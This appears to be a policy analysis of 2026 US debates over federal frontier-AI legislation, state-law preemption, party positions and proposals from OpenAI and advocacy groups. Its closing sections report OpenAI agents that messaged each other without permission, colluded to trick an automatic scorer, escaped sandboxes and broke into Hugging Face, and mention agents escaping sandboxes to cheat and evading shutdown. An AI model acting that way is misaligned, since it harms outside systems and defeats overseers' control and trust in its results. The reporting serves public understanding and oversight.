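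The Great American AI Act draft offered a compromise in June 2026. It would have barred state laws "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model for three years, while leaving deployment to the states. In exchange, it would have made most of the duties in the three state laws federal. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes this as "federalizing" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It lists two other California laws that the draft would wholly or partly preempt, one requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and one requiring watermarks on AI-generated media. Roll Call noted that the draft makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it.

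There is a sensible reason for dividing the work this way. A company can easily vary how it offers a chatbot from state to state, for example by checking users' ages in Utah but not in Ohio, but it can't train a separate frontier model for each state. If California limited the size of training runs, people in Texas would get the smaller model too, even though they can't vote in California.

The draft assigned much of the regulation of deployment to the federal government. Its definition of "development", which Bullock quotes, includes testing a model before deployment and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. A state law requiring safety tests before a model goes on sale would therefore probably count as regulating development, though most people would call it a rule about release.

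Courts might have moved the line even further. Bullock expects they would look at what a state law does, not just what it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban in effect did so. By the same reasoning, a state chatbot law might be preempted if developers could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks this could have happened to Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act and other child safety laws, even though they apply to the companies that operate chatbots.

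That possibility made the draft unpopular well beyond the groups that worry about catastrophic risk. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they objected to freezing state laws that protect children, workers and artists. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A ceiling prevents states from adding rules stricter than the federal ones, which a floor would allow.

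### The narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act

The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, replaced the general line between development and deployment with a list of three functions. Section 9 would preempt state rules on disclosing information about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate how companies and individuals use AI, and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. The change won over some critics, including the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, which now supports the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

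The draft would have stopped a state from limiting the pace of AI development by capping the size of training runs, because a cap plainly regulates development. Section 9 is narrower and doesn't clearly prohibit a cap, because a cap isn't a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. It does prohibit a state from requiring outside certification or "other approval" before a developer trains or releases a model, where the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. Read literally, the bill would prevent California from licensing training runs but might let it ban the largest ones. The sponsors can hardly have intended this. A developer would argue that a state cap conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole, and a court might well agree.

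State whistleblower protections would probably survive too. Section 9 covers disclosures made "by a developer", and an employee who goes to the authorities isn't the developer. California and Illinois both protect such employees, which would partly make up for the lack of protection in the federal bill.

The bill's effect on the rest of the three state laws is less certain. Under Section 9, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" in the three areas. California could argue that the obligations in SB 53 aren't new, since they were in force before Congress acted. But Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause targets statutes like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and the word "enforce" would add little to "adopt" if the clause covered only future laws. The sponsors could avoid a lawsuit by naming the three laws in the bill or deleting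 "new".

States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in would receive the reports developers send to the Under Secretary and could sue a developer for breaking the federal rules. The U.S. Attorney General could intervene in that lawsuit or put it on hold by starting a federal one. This would give some protection if the federal government neglected enforcement, but states could enforce only the rules Congress had written.

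### What if the federal duties never took effect?

The July bill would preempt state law more narrowly than the June draft, but the preemption would be permanent and would apply whether or not the federal duties were working.

The first problem is that states would lose their power over the three functions before the federal requirements began. Section 9 has no delayed start date, so if the bill became law on July 1, 2027, they would lose it that day. On the timetable worked out earlier, the federal channel for reporting incidents might not open until late December, so for about six months a developer might not have to report a critical safety incident to either level of government. Federal frameworks and audits would not be due until July 2028, and Illinois's audits, due to begin in January 2028, would never start. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation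 Research Institute, which supports the bill, said it wants state laws to stay in place until the federal replacements are ready.

A court could make the gap permanent. When judges find part of a statute unconstitutional, they usually try to remove only that part. If a developer persuaded a court that Congress can't give private verification organizations so much influence over the developer's business, the court might strike down Section 5, which creates the verification system, and leave Section 9 in place. States would then be unable to require outside verification, and the federal government would no longer require it.

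This objection is strongest when the constitutional flaw is specific to the federal government. If a court held that forcing a company to publish its safety framework violated free speech, SB 53 would probably fall too, and preemption would make little difference. A court might also decide that Congress wouldn't have wanted to preempt state laws without replacing them, and strike down the preemption along with the federal duties. But judges would have to infer that intention, because the bill doesn't state it. One more sentence in the bill would fix this by ending preemption of each function if the matching federal duty isn't in force.

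Even without a court ruling, an administration that disliked the bill could make a federal duty ineffective by writing weak rules for frameworks or taking years to license the first verification organization. Bullock raised a similar worry about the June draft, noting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

### One national rule, or freedom for the states

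The usual argument for a single federal rule is that companies can't cope with fifty different state rules. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to "prevent a patchwork of state regulations", and Trump made the same complaint in November 2025 when he called for "one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). This is not yet much of a problem for frontier models, because only three states have comprehensive laws, and those laws are so similar that a developer can satisfy all of them by following the strictest. It would become serious if several states set conflicting conditions on training.

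Bullock makes a better argument, which is about competence. If AI becomes as dangerous as many people in the field expect, regulating it will involve classified information, technical experts and detailed rules that officials revise often. Only the federal government has the resources for that, and it needs years to hire people and learn how to do the job. Illinois's audit law, for example, requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency express power to define them. Bullock therefore expects auditors to compete by being lenient, and Illinois has no licensing system to discipline them, like the one proposed for federal verifiers.

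This is a strong reason to pass a federal law but a much weaker reason to override state laws. Federal and state governments both enforce rules on pollution and consumer fraud, and a California AI office would not make a federal one less competent. Bullock himself concluded that the June draft was the best federal framework proposed so far, but that its broad preemption would still make it harmful on balance.

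The main argument for letting states regulate is that they have acted and Congress hasn't. Bullock notes that some of the draft's transparency provisions are "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53, so Congress would have had less to draw on if it had preempted state laws in 2025. He is more worried about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. State legislatures have found it far easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and models are improving quickly. A federal law that suits the models of 2026 could therefore keep blocking stricter state laws long after it had become inadequate.

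State laws can also help keep AI regulation in place when federal policy changes. A president who opposes AI regulation can weaken a federal program in months, but can't do the same to enforcement by California's attorney general. But if a state makes a bad rule, such as a testing requirement that no developer knows how to meet, the rest of the country has to live with it until the state changes it or a court blocks it.

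The newest proposals, Trahan's November revisions to the FRONTIER Act and the December draft of the SAFE AI Act, would make the federal duties a minimum that states may exceed. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, for instance, New York could shorten it to 24 hours, but California could not keep its 15-day deadline. Some Republicans have supported a similar approach. Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption* (2026) describes a bill from Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would preempt state laws only where they conflict with its own provisions.

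A federal minimum also keeps state protections from disappearing without a replacement, because state laws that meet it stay in force whatever happens to the federal ones. But it gives companies little of the uniformity they want. A single large state could still set the strictest rule for the whole country, including a limit on the pace of development, unless a court found that the limit conflicted with federal law. Preventing a patchwork of state laws was one of Obernolte's main reasons for the July bill, and he has not formally joined the revised one.

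## Where do Republicans and Democrats agree, and where do they divide?

Members of both parties have sponsored bills that would make developers publish safety frameworks, report incidents and accept outside testing, or that would let the government stop a dangerous model. The lead sponsors of a pause on development are Democrats and Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them. Bills described as bipartisan often have only one prominent Republican supporter, however, and President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have resisted binding rules of either kind. The dispute over testing is therefore mostly between these two leaders and members of both parties, while the dispute over pace also splits the Democrats.

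### What has sponsors in both parties

The table lists the lead sponsors of the main proposals, along with members who have called for a measure without introducing a bill. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan are Democratic senators. A dash means no Republican appears to have sponsored the measure.

| Measure | Republicans | Democrats and independents |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks, incident reports, outside audits | Obernolte | Trahan |
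| Testing by the government | Hawley, Maloy | Blumenthal, Jacobs, Beyer |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | Obernolte, Moran, Maloy | Trahan, Lieu, Jacobs, Beyer |
| Power for an agency to limit growth in capabilities | Maloy | Jacobs, Beyer |
| Approval before release | — | Schiff, Sanders, Casar |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | — | Van Hollen, Casar |
| Pause on advanced development | — | Sanders, Casar, Slotkin |
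| Review of plans before development; a new department | — | Sanders, Casar |

Some Republicans support rules on AI development as well as deployment. Rep. Celeste Maloy of Utah is a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, which would let an agency limit how fast a developer's models improve. Sen. Josh Hawley's bill would have officials recommend licensing requirements and study options as drastic as nationalization. Both bills leave any decision to slow development to an agency or a later Congress. No Republican seems to have sponsored a bill that would itself halt development.

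The September letter to House leaders shows roughly how far the agreement extends. Three of the ten signers were Republicans: Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the signers asked the House to strengthen "AI oversight, security, and transparency" and noted that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. Obernolte, Trahan and Ted Lieu all signed, although they had disagreed about the June draft.

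Democrats were pushing harder on their own. Stan (2026), in *Action, not vacation*, reported that 107 House Democrats, about half the party's House members, asked Johnson to cancel the autumn recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Johnson did not, and no bill had enough support to pass then, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

### Republicans: who should hold the power?

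Democrats generally want heavier regulation than Republicans do, but *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found members "all over the map" within both parties. Much of the disagreement among Republicans is about whether Congress needs to write any rules.

In September, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Roll Call also quotes him as saying that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Still, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in June, and ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says it also asked OpenAI that month to hold back GPT-5.6. Trump seems to think the president should be able to restrict a model when he sees fit, without a statute that specifies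 when or how.

Johnson objects to forcing AI companies to slow down. He said that "they can self-regulate" and that "if they want to slow it down, they should", but he ruled out a moratorium because he thinks the United States would lose its edge over China. By that reasoning, he would accept the two-week pause that OpenAI chose in August but oppose a law requiring it.

Hawley wants to turn the testing that the executive branch already does into a legal duty. He told reporters that he welcomed the administration's informal testing and would like to "put a little more process around it". The bill is stricter than that suggests, with fines of at least $1 million a day, but his description may be the best argument for winning other Republicans' votes. Sen. Richard Blumenthal, his Democratic co-sponsor, puts more weight on urgency. In their joint letter, which Solender obtained, the two wrote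 that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer".

Sen. Ted Cruz of Texas has moved further than most. In September 2025 he proposed a regulatory "sandbox" that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules for two years at a time. He said it was "not a free pass" because people creating or using AI would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else, according to Claims Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). Companies would also have to outline the risks and how they would reduce them. A year later he was helping to write the Senate bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

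Gizmodo's *The Future of AI Is in Ted Cruz's Hands Now* reports that Cruz still warns against sweeping regulation, and that his staff expected "targeted" action in "truly novel circumstances". Todd Young, an Indiana Republican on Cruz's committee, recalled that Cruz had at first wanted no AI legislation, but thought he had since changed his mind. Cruz has also worked with Sen. Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, on a commission to advise Congress on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Warnock Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* describes the commission as "non-regulatory", so it would add no duties for developers.

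Obernolte wants one national rule to replace the patchwork of state ones, but his own leaders have given him limited help. In June, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Scalise supported overriding state laws but said he opposed "any form of preventing innovation". Obernolte therefore needed a bill light enough for Scalise but strong enough for Democrats to accept displacing state laws, and he could plausibly lose support from both parties. He introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan in July, but as of early December he had not formally joined her November revision, according to Hashim and colleagues.

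Other Republicans take positions between Trump's and Hawley's. Sen. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to design its own rules first, in something like a Manhattan Project, after which Congress could "codify some of them". Thune called the bill he was writing with Klobuchar the "right approach", but his deputy, John Barrasso, didn't expect a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that week, despite heavy news coverage of the subject.

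### Democrats: how far to go

Nearly all the Democrats prominent in this debate want binding rules. They have argued among themselves about how much state law to give up in exchange and whether to slow development.

The first argument broke out in June, when Trahan released the draft she had written with Obernolte. She said it would address the threats from AI "without smothering American innovation". (Johnson used almost the same words in September to argue against regulation, saying that Congress should "not smother American innovation".) A House Democratic commission on AI led by Lieu, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey rejected the draft the day she released it, saying that it did "not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for talks. Lieu agreed with Trahan about the urgency, but said that "in Congress, you have to build a consensus",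 and that she hadn't. The AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the draft's preemption of state laws.

Trahan's rewrite in July undid some of the damage. In September, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited her work as an example of what the party was doing on AI. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the change shows that the draft process worked as it should. He notes that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had thought the draft harmful on balance, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

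Trahan said in September that the bill should "just be the start". She also defended putting AI safety in the Commerce Department, "where the public can see it", rather than in the national security agencies. Lieu promised that his commission would give Jeffries its own framework by the end of the year.

The second argument is newer and moving quickly. Sanders has declared AI a national emergency and wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He told CNN that "people are beginning to wake up", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reported on December 7 that Slotkin wanted an immediate pause on building advanced models and data centers. "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing," she said. Her support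 matters because she comes from outside Sanders's wing of the party. She is a former CIA analyst who won her seat in 2024 in a state Trump carried.

A ban on recursive self-improvement would fall between a pause and a testing law. Sen. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants the Senate to "consider" such a ban. In a letter to his party's leadership candidates (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he says the aim is to prevent AI systems from "autonomously advancing beyond our ability to control them". He also asks how best to promote competition and open-source AI, so he is not proposing to slow the whole field.

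Van Hollen went further, saying Congress should prohibit recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents evade shutdown mechanisms and other human controls (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). This could be read to cover all automated AI research or only research that produces uncontrollable agents. A senator who thinks a general pause is too blunt could support either version. Rep. Greg Casar hopes some Republicans could too, though no prominent Republican seems to have backed either one yet.

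Outsiders in the two parties sometimes appear at the same events or raise similar ideas. Trahan spoke in September at an event that also featured Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. In June, Sanders proposed a public fund that would own half of each major AI company, and Trump told reporters that he would discuss federal stakes with the companies himself. Sanders wanted voting shares and board seats so that the government could "block decisions that hurt our citizens", which could in principle include a decision to train a dangerous model. Trump, as Roll Call quotes him, talked instead about the money and about making the public "a partner".

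### The argument over a select committee

Senate Democrats also disagree about which committee should write the rules. Congress does most of its work in permanent committees that guard their subjects closely, and AI falls under nearly all of them. Roughly 37% of the Senate's AI bills in this Congress went to Cruz's Commerce Committee, according to Lawfare, and the next two committees got 16% and 9%. The other 38% or so were spread among the rest.

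Keith (2026) reported on September 29, in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, that Sen. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan Senate select committee, a panel created for one subject, to coordinate AI policy. Sen. Ruben Gallego of Arizona had made a similar request, and his office lists national security, jobs, children, elections and energy among the subjects he wanted the committee to examine. Lieu had privately suggested a House version to Democratic leaders.

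Hickenlooper revived the idea of a select committee on AI after the election. He addressed his letter to Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, and Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for majority leader. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes the party debating how to put safeguards in place fast.

Van Hollen replied by proposing a joint committee with members from both chambers. He said that the Senate "moves like a glacier compared to the rushing stream" of AI risks. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a group of experts who advised Congress until it cut their funding in 1995. Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on "comprehensive legislation", but did not mention a new committee.

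The case for a new AI committee is that a few members could spend all their time on a subject most of their colleagues deal with only occasionally. How much they could do with that knowledge would depend on the committee's powers. The Senate's select committee on intelligence writes legislation, but the House select committee on China could only investigate and recommend, so its ideas still had to go through the standing committees. An AI committee that couldn't write legislation would add a step to the process, and setting it up would use up part of a two-year Congress. If it could write legislation, it would take work away from the chairs of the standing committees, whose help any congressional leader needs.

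The proposals also differ in how partisan they are. Luján and Gallego asked for a bipartisan body, while Hickenlooper wrote that his would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". Democrats will need Republican votes, but Republicans have little reason to join a committee promoted as a way to help Democrats.

In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) care more about whether the Senate's work on AI is public than about which committee does it. They fault Schumer for conducting much of that work behind closed doors in 2023, through off-the-record meetings for senators. The meetings produced a list of priorities the following year but no frontier safety law.

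In late November, 16 Democratic senators publicly backed Schumer and six, including Sanders and Slotkin, backed Van Hollen, while about 31 were undecided or had unclear positions. Mesa's article on the filibuster refers to Schumer's victory, so the standing committees will probably keep the lead. For frontier models that mainly means the Commerce Committee, where Maria Cantwell of Washington is the senior Democrat and would normally replace Cruz as chair. She opposes a light-touch approach, won't accept preemption if the federal standard is weak, and has called for "independent testing and real safeguards". This change of chair may affect the rules on frontier models more than any select committee would.

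### What the midterms changed

Until January, Johnson and Thune decide which bills reach the House and Senate floors, and Republican chairs decide which bills their committees take up. Democrats take over those decisions when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, so a bill like Trahan's would no longer need Johnson's permission to get a House vote. Her office says she will push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and for a law making clear that companies are responsible when their AI systems cause harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

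The new majority could also make the companies answer questions. In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints, but they couldn't compel an answer. According to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026), only Johnson could have made the chief executives testify under oath. In October, senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report cases in which their AI tools had acted in unintended ways. From January they will have subpoena power. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) keep a running list of the inquiries that members have promised in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. The list also covers chips, data centers and the industry's ties to the White House. Casar has already said that AI executives should testify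 under oath.

These investigations don't need the president's signature, but laws generally do. Senate Democrats will need four Republican votes to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 if every senator voted, as well as two-thirds of the House. Four Republican senators could plausibly vote for Hawley's testing bill, but it seems very unlikely that 11 would vote against Trump on a pause.

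To get around a veto, Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as the defense bill, so that Trump would have to veto the whole bill to block them. Republicans tried this in 2025 with preemption of state AI laws and failed. Short provisions on testing or incident reports would fit into such a bill more easily than a new department would.

Trump might also sign a law close to what he has already accepted. His September accord calls for outside auditors, as does the FRONTIER Act. He would probably find it harder to sign a law that stops companies from building models, because he has called the danger a hoax.

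A disaster could change how members of Congress vote. Solender observes that Congress now tends to pass major bipartisan laws after crises, as it did in the two years following the pandemic's start and the attack on the Capitol. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment firm Raymond James, thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and said the probability of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". Investors also seemed to take the possibility seriously. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly on fears that the new Congress would slow AI development and partly on doubts about the industry's spending.

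Even Democrats will have to divide their time between frontier safety and other issues. In the days after the election, Schumer named consumers' electricity costs as one of his priorities. Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". At the other end of the party, Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies.

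### What OpenAI and its critics ask for

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for Congress published in June, proposes most of the measures that have support in both parties. Developers would publish frameworks, secure their weights, undergo annual audits and protect whistleblowers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release.

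OpenAI also asks for firm limits on that evaluation. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments", and if it missed a legal deadline for finishing, the developer could release the model without penalty. A staff shortage at CAISI therefore couldn't delay a release past the deadline, but it might leave the testing unfinished, so the proposal depends on Congress funding the work. In return, OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

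Its proposed reporting duty covers safety incidents "involving deployed models". The attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later came from models in an internal evaluation, so a law with that wording might not have required a report. OpenAI has since supported the FRONTIER Act, which covers unreleased models.

The blueprint says that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", and that governments should make them through democratic processes. It doesn't propose a limit. It calls for CAISI to develop ways of measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement, and for regular outside assessments of internal use, so that officials would know more if they ever had to decide.

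The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that developers still choose their own standards. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August, proposes that the government set minimum standards that could rise over time but never reduce the public's margin of safety. Government examiners would test models and inspect companies, somewhat as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private verifiers could share the work later if a healthy market for them emerged, but only the government could judge whether a framework was good enough.

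ARI, which finds the FRONTIER Act too weak, proposes covering developers that have started training a model with more than 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the proposal has no revenue test, it would cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale, which the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers would not. King, an analyst who supports the Act, wants to close the same gap by classifying a company as "very large" if it passes either the revenue or the spending test. He also wants officials to be able to lower the compute threshold.

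ARI's proposal would affect development more directly than OpenAI's. Its emergency orders could halt training, internal use or release, but would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. A developer would reach a judge much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, whose first order can last 45 days. Developers' frameworks would also have to state the conditions for stopping development. If a developer and its examiners disagreed on whether a precaution was adequate, ARI thinks work should stop until they settled the dispute. That could delay a training run by weeks, and it would give examiners a lot of leverage.

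Every three months, companies would also tell the government how far they had automated their own research, including the share of computing devoted to autonomous work and the share of results that a person had examined. A company that honestly reported a surprising figure would face no penalty for the disclosure itself. ARI argues that companies hold the evidence on whether automated research accelerates out of control or stalls, and that they have reasons to keep it private.

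ARI's minimum demands are more modest than its full proposal. The group lists six conditions that a federal law must meet before it overrides any state rule, including mandatory standards and testing before release. The condition on restricting dangerous models covers only deployment, requiring a fair procedure to "prohibit, restrict, or pause" it. A bill with no power over training could apparently meet all six conditions, so even a group that wants such a power treats control over release as the essential requirement.

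### What voters have told pollsters

The public is much less divided about safety rules than Congress is. A Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek reported in December found that 91% of Americans think the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74% don't trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

The 91% who chose guardrails must include most of the Republicans polled. Even if Republicans were 30% of the sample and everyone who didn't choose guardrails was a Republican, 70% of Republicans would have chosen them. Johnson's view that companies can police themselves is therefore probably unpopular with his own voters. In a Reuters poll published in October, most voters also wanted new government rules for AI and thought that neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough.

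These answers can't measure support for slowing development. A "guardrail" could be a published report or a ban on superintelligence, and people who want the first may well oppose the second. The word also makes it easy to say yes, because it suggests safety but no tradeoffs. To find out whether voters want slower development, a pollster would have to name something they might give up for it, such as earlier medical advances or a lead over China, and then compare the answers by party.

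Election results are even harder to interpret. In NBC's exit poll, more than half of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Hickok and Rotenberg, but the question combined two issues. Someone angry about a new data center's effect on their electricity bill would give the same answer as someone afraid of losing control of AI. The first voter might welcome a moratorium on data centers but get nothing from a testing law.

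## Is a check before release enough?

A check before release can catch many of the ways that customers might misuse a model. But it comes too late to prevent accidents during testing, and a developer can avoid it by using the model only internally. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal test, and in November METR estimated that AI was greatly speeding up research at Anthropic. Rules on containment and internal use would cover much of what this check misses without capping training, but a company that followed them could still use AI to build its next models faster.

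### The case for regulating release and use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made perhaps the best case for regulating how people use AI. Their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* uses the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails people a link to a fake website to steal their passwords. If someone asks a model for a persuasive email about an overdue invoice, the model usually can't tell whether that person is an accountant or a thief. The harmful part is the link, which the criminal can add later. An email filter or a web browser can examine the link, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defenses in those tools.

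Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* extends the argument to much more capable systems. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, banks and factories have to reorganize their work before they benefit much from a new tool. That would give regulators time to see harms and write rules for each setting. They also distinguish capability from power. A model that could run a power station can't do so until someone connects it, so a law can limit what people let AI control without limiting what developers build.

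Regulating deployment also has practical advantages. Officials can repeat a hacking test on a finished model, with the safeguards customers will get, and compare the results with a written standard. Halfway through training, nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do. A rule on AI in hiring or medical diagnosis also doesn't affect a university group that trains models in order to study them.

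Anthropic has proposed a strict check at release. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology describes the proposal in a commentary on OpenAI's June blueprint. The government would test models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, and could block or reverse the deployment of any that failed.

The argument is strongest for misuse by customers. A fraudster can't misuse a model without access to it, so little of that harm happens before release unless someone steals the weights. The argument is weaker for harm a model causes while only its developer has access to it.

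### What happened at OpenAI in July

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated the agents' behavior from July 7 to 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and helped each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

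The agents most often joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting their answers. They wrongly believed it would fail them if it detected that they had cheated. The investigators found only rare signs that agents wanted to deceive people. Nothing here suggests hostility toward Hugging Face, but the company still had to deal with a serious break-in.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27. Staff on call traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. The agents also got into other outside systems, including those of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

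The main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20. The following day its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

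OpenAI limited the outside investigation to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, so METR and Redwood did not assess the company's safeguards or its response. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they were still compromising its infrastructure after July 13. The investigation did not cover either period.

Commenters on the LessWrong version of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, had further complaints. The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, although one of those models had taken part in the incident. However, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when the first set of data was inadequate. The findings about the agents' motives are probably sound for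 that one week, but they can't explain how the behavior arose in training.

### What a release check would have caught

An internal model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. OpenAI deactivated the internal model afterward, so officials might never have examined it if the law had required tests only before release.

If OpenAI had submitted the model for release instead, good testers could have discovered that it would cheat, especially by setting tasks that had no honest solution. (According to a LessWrong commenter, the investigators estimated that 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs were impossible to attack in the intended way.) But testers who ran one agent at a time would have missed the cooperation between agents. More than 50 agents were posting messages within a few hours of the first one.

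Even if testers had found all this, officials might reasonably have approved the release. OpenAI says in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company was judging its own controls after the event, but the claim is plausible because the evaluation ran the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. A release check would normally examine the product with its safeguards on, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in the laboratory.

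A release check could even make such accidents more common, because someone has to run tests like these to find out how well a model can hack before it goes on sale. A law that required more such tests without rules on containment would create more chances for a model to escape.

The incident also raises a problem for the distinction between capability and power. Nobody at OpenAI had given the agents access to Hugging Face. The agents got it by using the abilities OpenAI was testing. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to limit what AI systems can reach still makes sense, but developers need to follow it too, well before they have a product to sell.

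METR says that Anthropic has reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Most were presumably less serious than the July attack, but together they suggest a general weakness in how developers test their models.

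### What METR found at Anthropic

Internal models could also speed up a company's research so much that outsiders can't keep track of it. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed public evidence on this. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

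The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

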